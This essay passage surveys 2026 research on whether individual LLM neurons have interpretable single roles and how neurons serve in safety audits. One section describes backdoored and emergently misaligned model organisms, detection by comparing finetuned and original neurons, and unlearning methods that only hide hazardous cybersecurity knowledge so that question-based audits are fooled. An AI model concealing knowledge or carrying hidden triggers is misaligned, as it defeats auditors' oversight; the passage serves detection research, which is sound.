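Early attempts to say what individual neurons represent went badly. Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In one, a rater scored how well each neuron in a small model fitted an interpretation, and the median score was 0 out of 14. The other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers usually blamed superposition, in which unrelated concepts share the same neurons.

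Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, thinks this explanation was mostly wrong. The essay counts the positive and negative activity of each neuron separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An apparent second function is often an extension of the first. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are not adjacent.

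The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include, as Cammarata acknowledges. A generous rater might say that a neuron that responds to complaints, scams and foreign names has one job, "suspicious customers". For the refund audit, the three would have to be separate concepts.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its specialised blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts of the network activated each neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one with a much larger causal effect than the rest.

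AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge that had read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Putting these estimates into the model in place of the neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone after removing it.
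- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because the description has to stand in for the neuron inside the model. If a description of a "scam" neuron predicted its activity on only some scam emails, much of the damage would remain. The comparison with random text is easier to pass. Both "scam" and "customer complaint" would separate refund requests from random text, so high accuracy wouldn't show which name was right.

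The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and the share of error caused by removing weak ones is an average over ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for malicious prompts, nonsense, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, all of which matter to auditors. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' closed models.

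A small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. The model that Goodfire tested has one expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. Including that expert raised the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%.

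Even if every neuron had a perfect name, an auditor of a large model couldn't read all the neurons that affect a single refund decision. The auditor would need a way to select the few that determined the decision, then test whether the rest could be ignored.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that researchers have often missed names for neurons by looking mostly at the inputs that activate them. They instead applied the J-lens to what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron helps produce "John" for two questions with little in common, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

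Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meanings across most of the network. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. An auditor who removes a single neuron may therefore see no effect even when the neuron's name is accurate.

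These results conflict with a demonstration by Guide Labs. The company took random neuron directions from three open-weight models, looked at the words each one promoted most, and found no clear pattern. Part of the difference may come from the method, since Guide Labs projected the directions straight into the vocabulary instead of using the J-lens. Neurons that matter for particular outputs may also be easier to name than neurons picked at random.

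### Neurons in an audit

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined whether neurons are useful for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering directions, they worked about as well as trained ones.

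Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used three kinds of model organism. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. The third kind had undergone subliminal learning, picking up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and they also built methods that find them from the models' weights.

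This method suits an auditor who doesn't know what trigger to try. If the shop had finetuned an open-weight model on its past refund decisions, the auditor could look for the neurons that changed most and find one that promotes "scam" or "foreign". But the method needs the original model as well as the finetuned one. It could also miss a bias that the original already had, because the neurons behind it might not have changed.

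Shone and Dunlap also applied the comparison to models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through a mechanism that worked like a backdoor. An auditor who only asked the models questions could have concluded from their wrong answers that the knowledge was gone.

### The missing experiment

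No published study appears to compare built-in and recovered concepts on the same task in otherwise matched models. Basu and colleagues came closest by trying to correct the same kind of medical error in Steerling-8B and Qwen. But those models differ in training, vocabulary size and general ability, so different results wouldn't show whether built-in or recovered concepts work better.

A fair comparison would start with pairs of models that had the same training data and computation, one with a concept module and one without. Guide Labs has already trained such pairs at small sizes. Researchers would then teach both models in some pairs to decide refunds with a hidden flaw, such as refusing customers whose English is imperfect. The flaw would match a concept on the built-in list in only half of the flawed pairs, to test whether auditors can also find flaws the developer did not anticipate.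 Other pairs would have no flaw, to measure false alarms.

The auditors wouldn't know which flaw to look for, or whether there was one. One group would have the built-in scores, another would use recovery tools on the ordinary model, and a control group would see only the inputs and outputs. A fourth group should use recovery tools on the model with built-in concepts, because otherwise a success for the built-in scores could just mean that training with concepts makes a model easier to read by any method.

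Each group would have to name the cause of the refusals and predict how particular changes to the model would affect new requests. The researchers would score both answers and record how much time and computation the auditors used. They should also include flaws that depend on two steps, such as "foreign" leading to "scam", because a list of scores after the last layer may do well on simple flaws and poorly on these.
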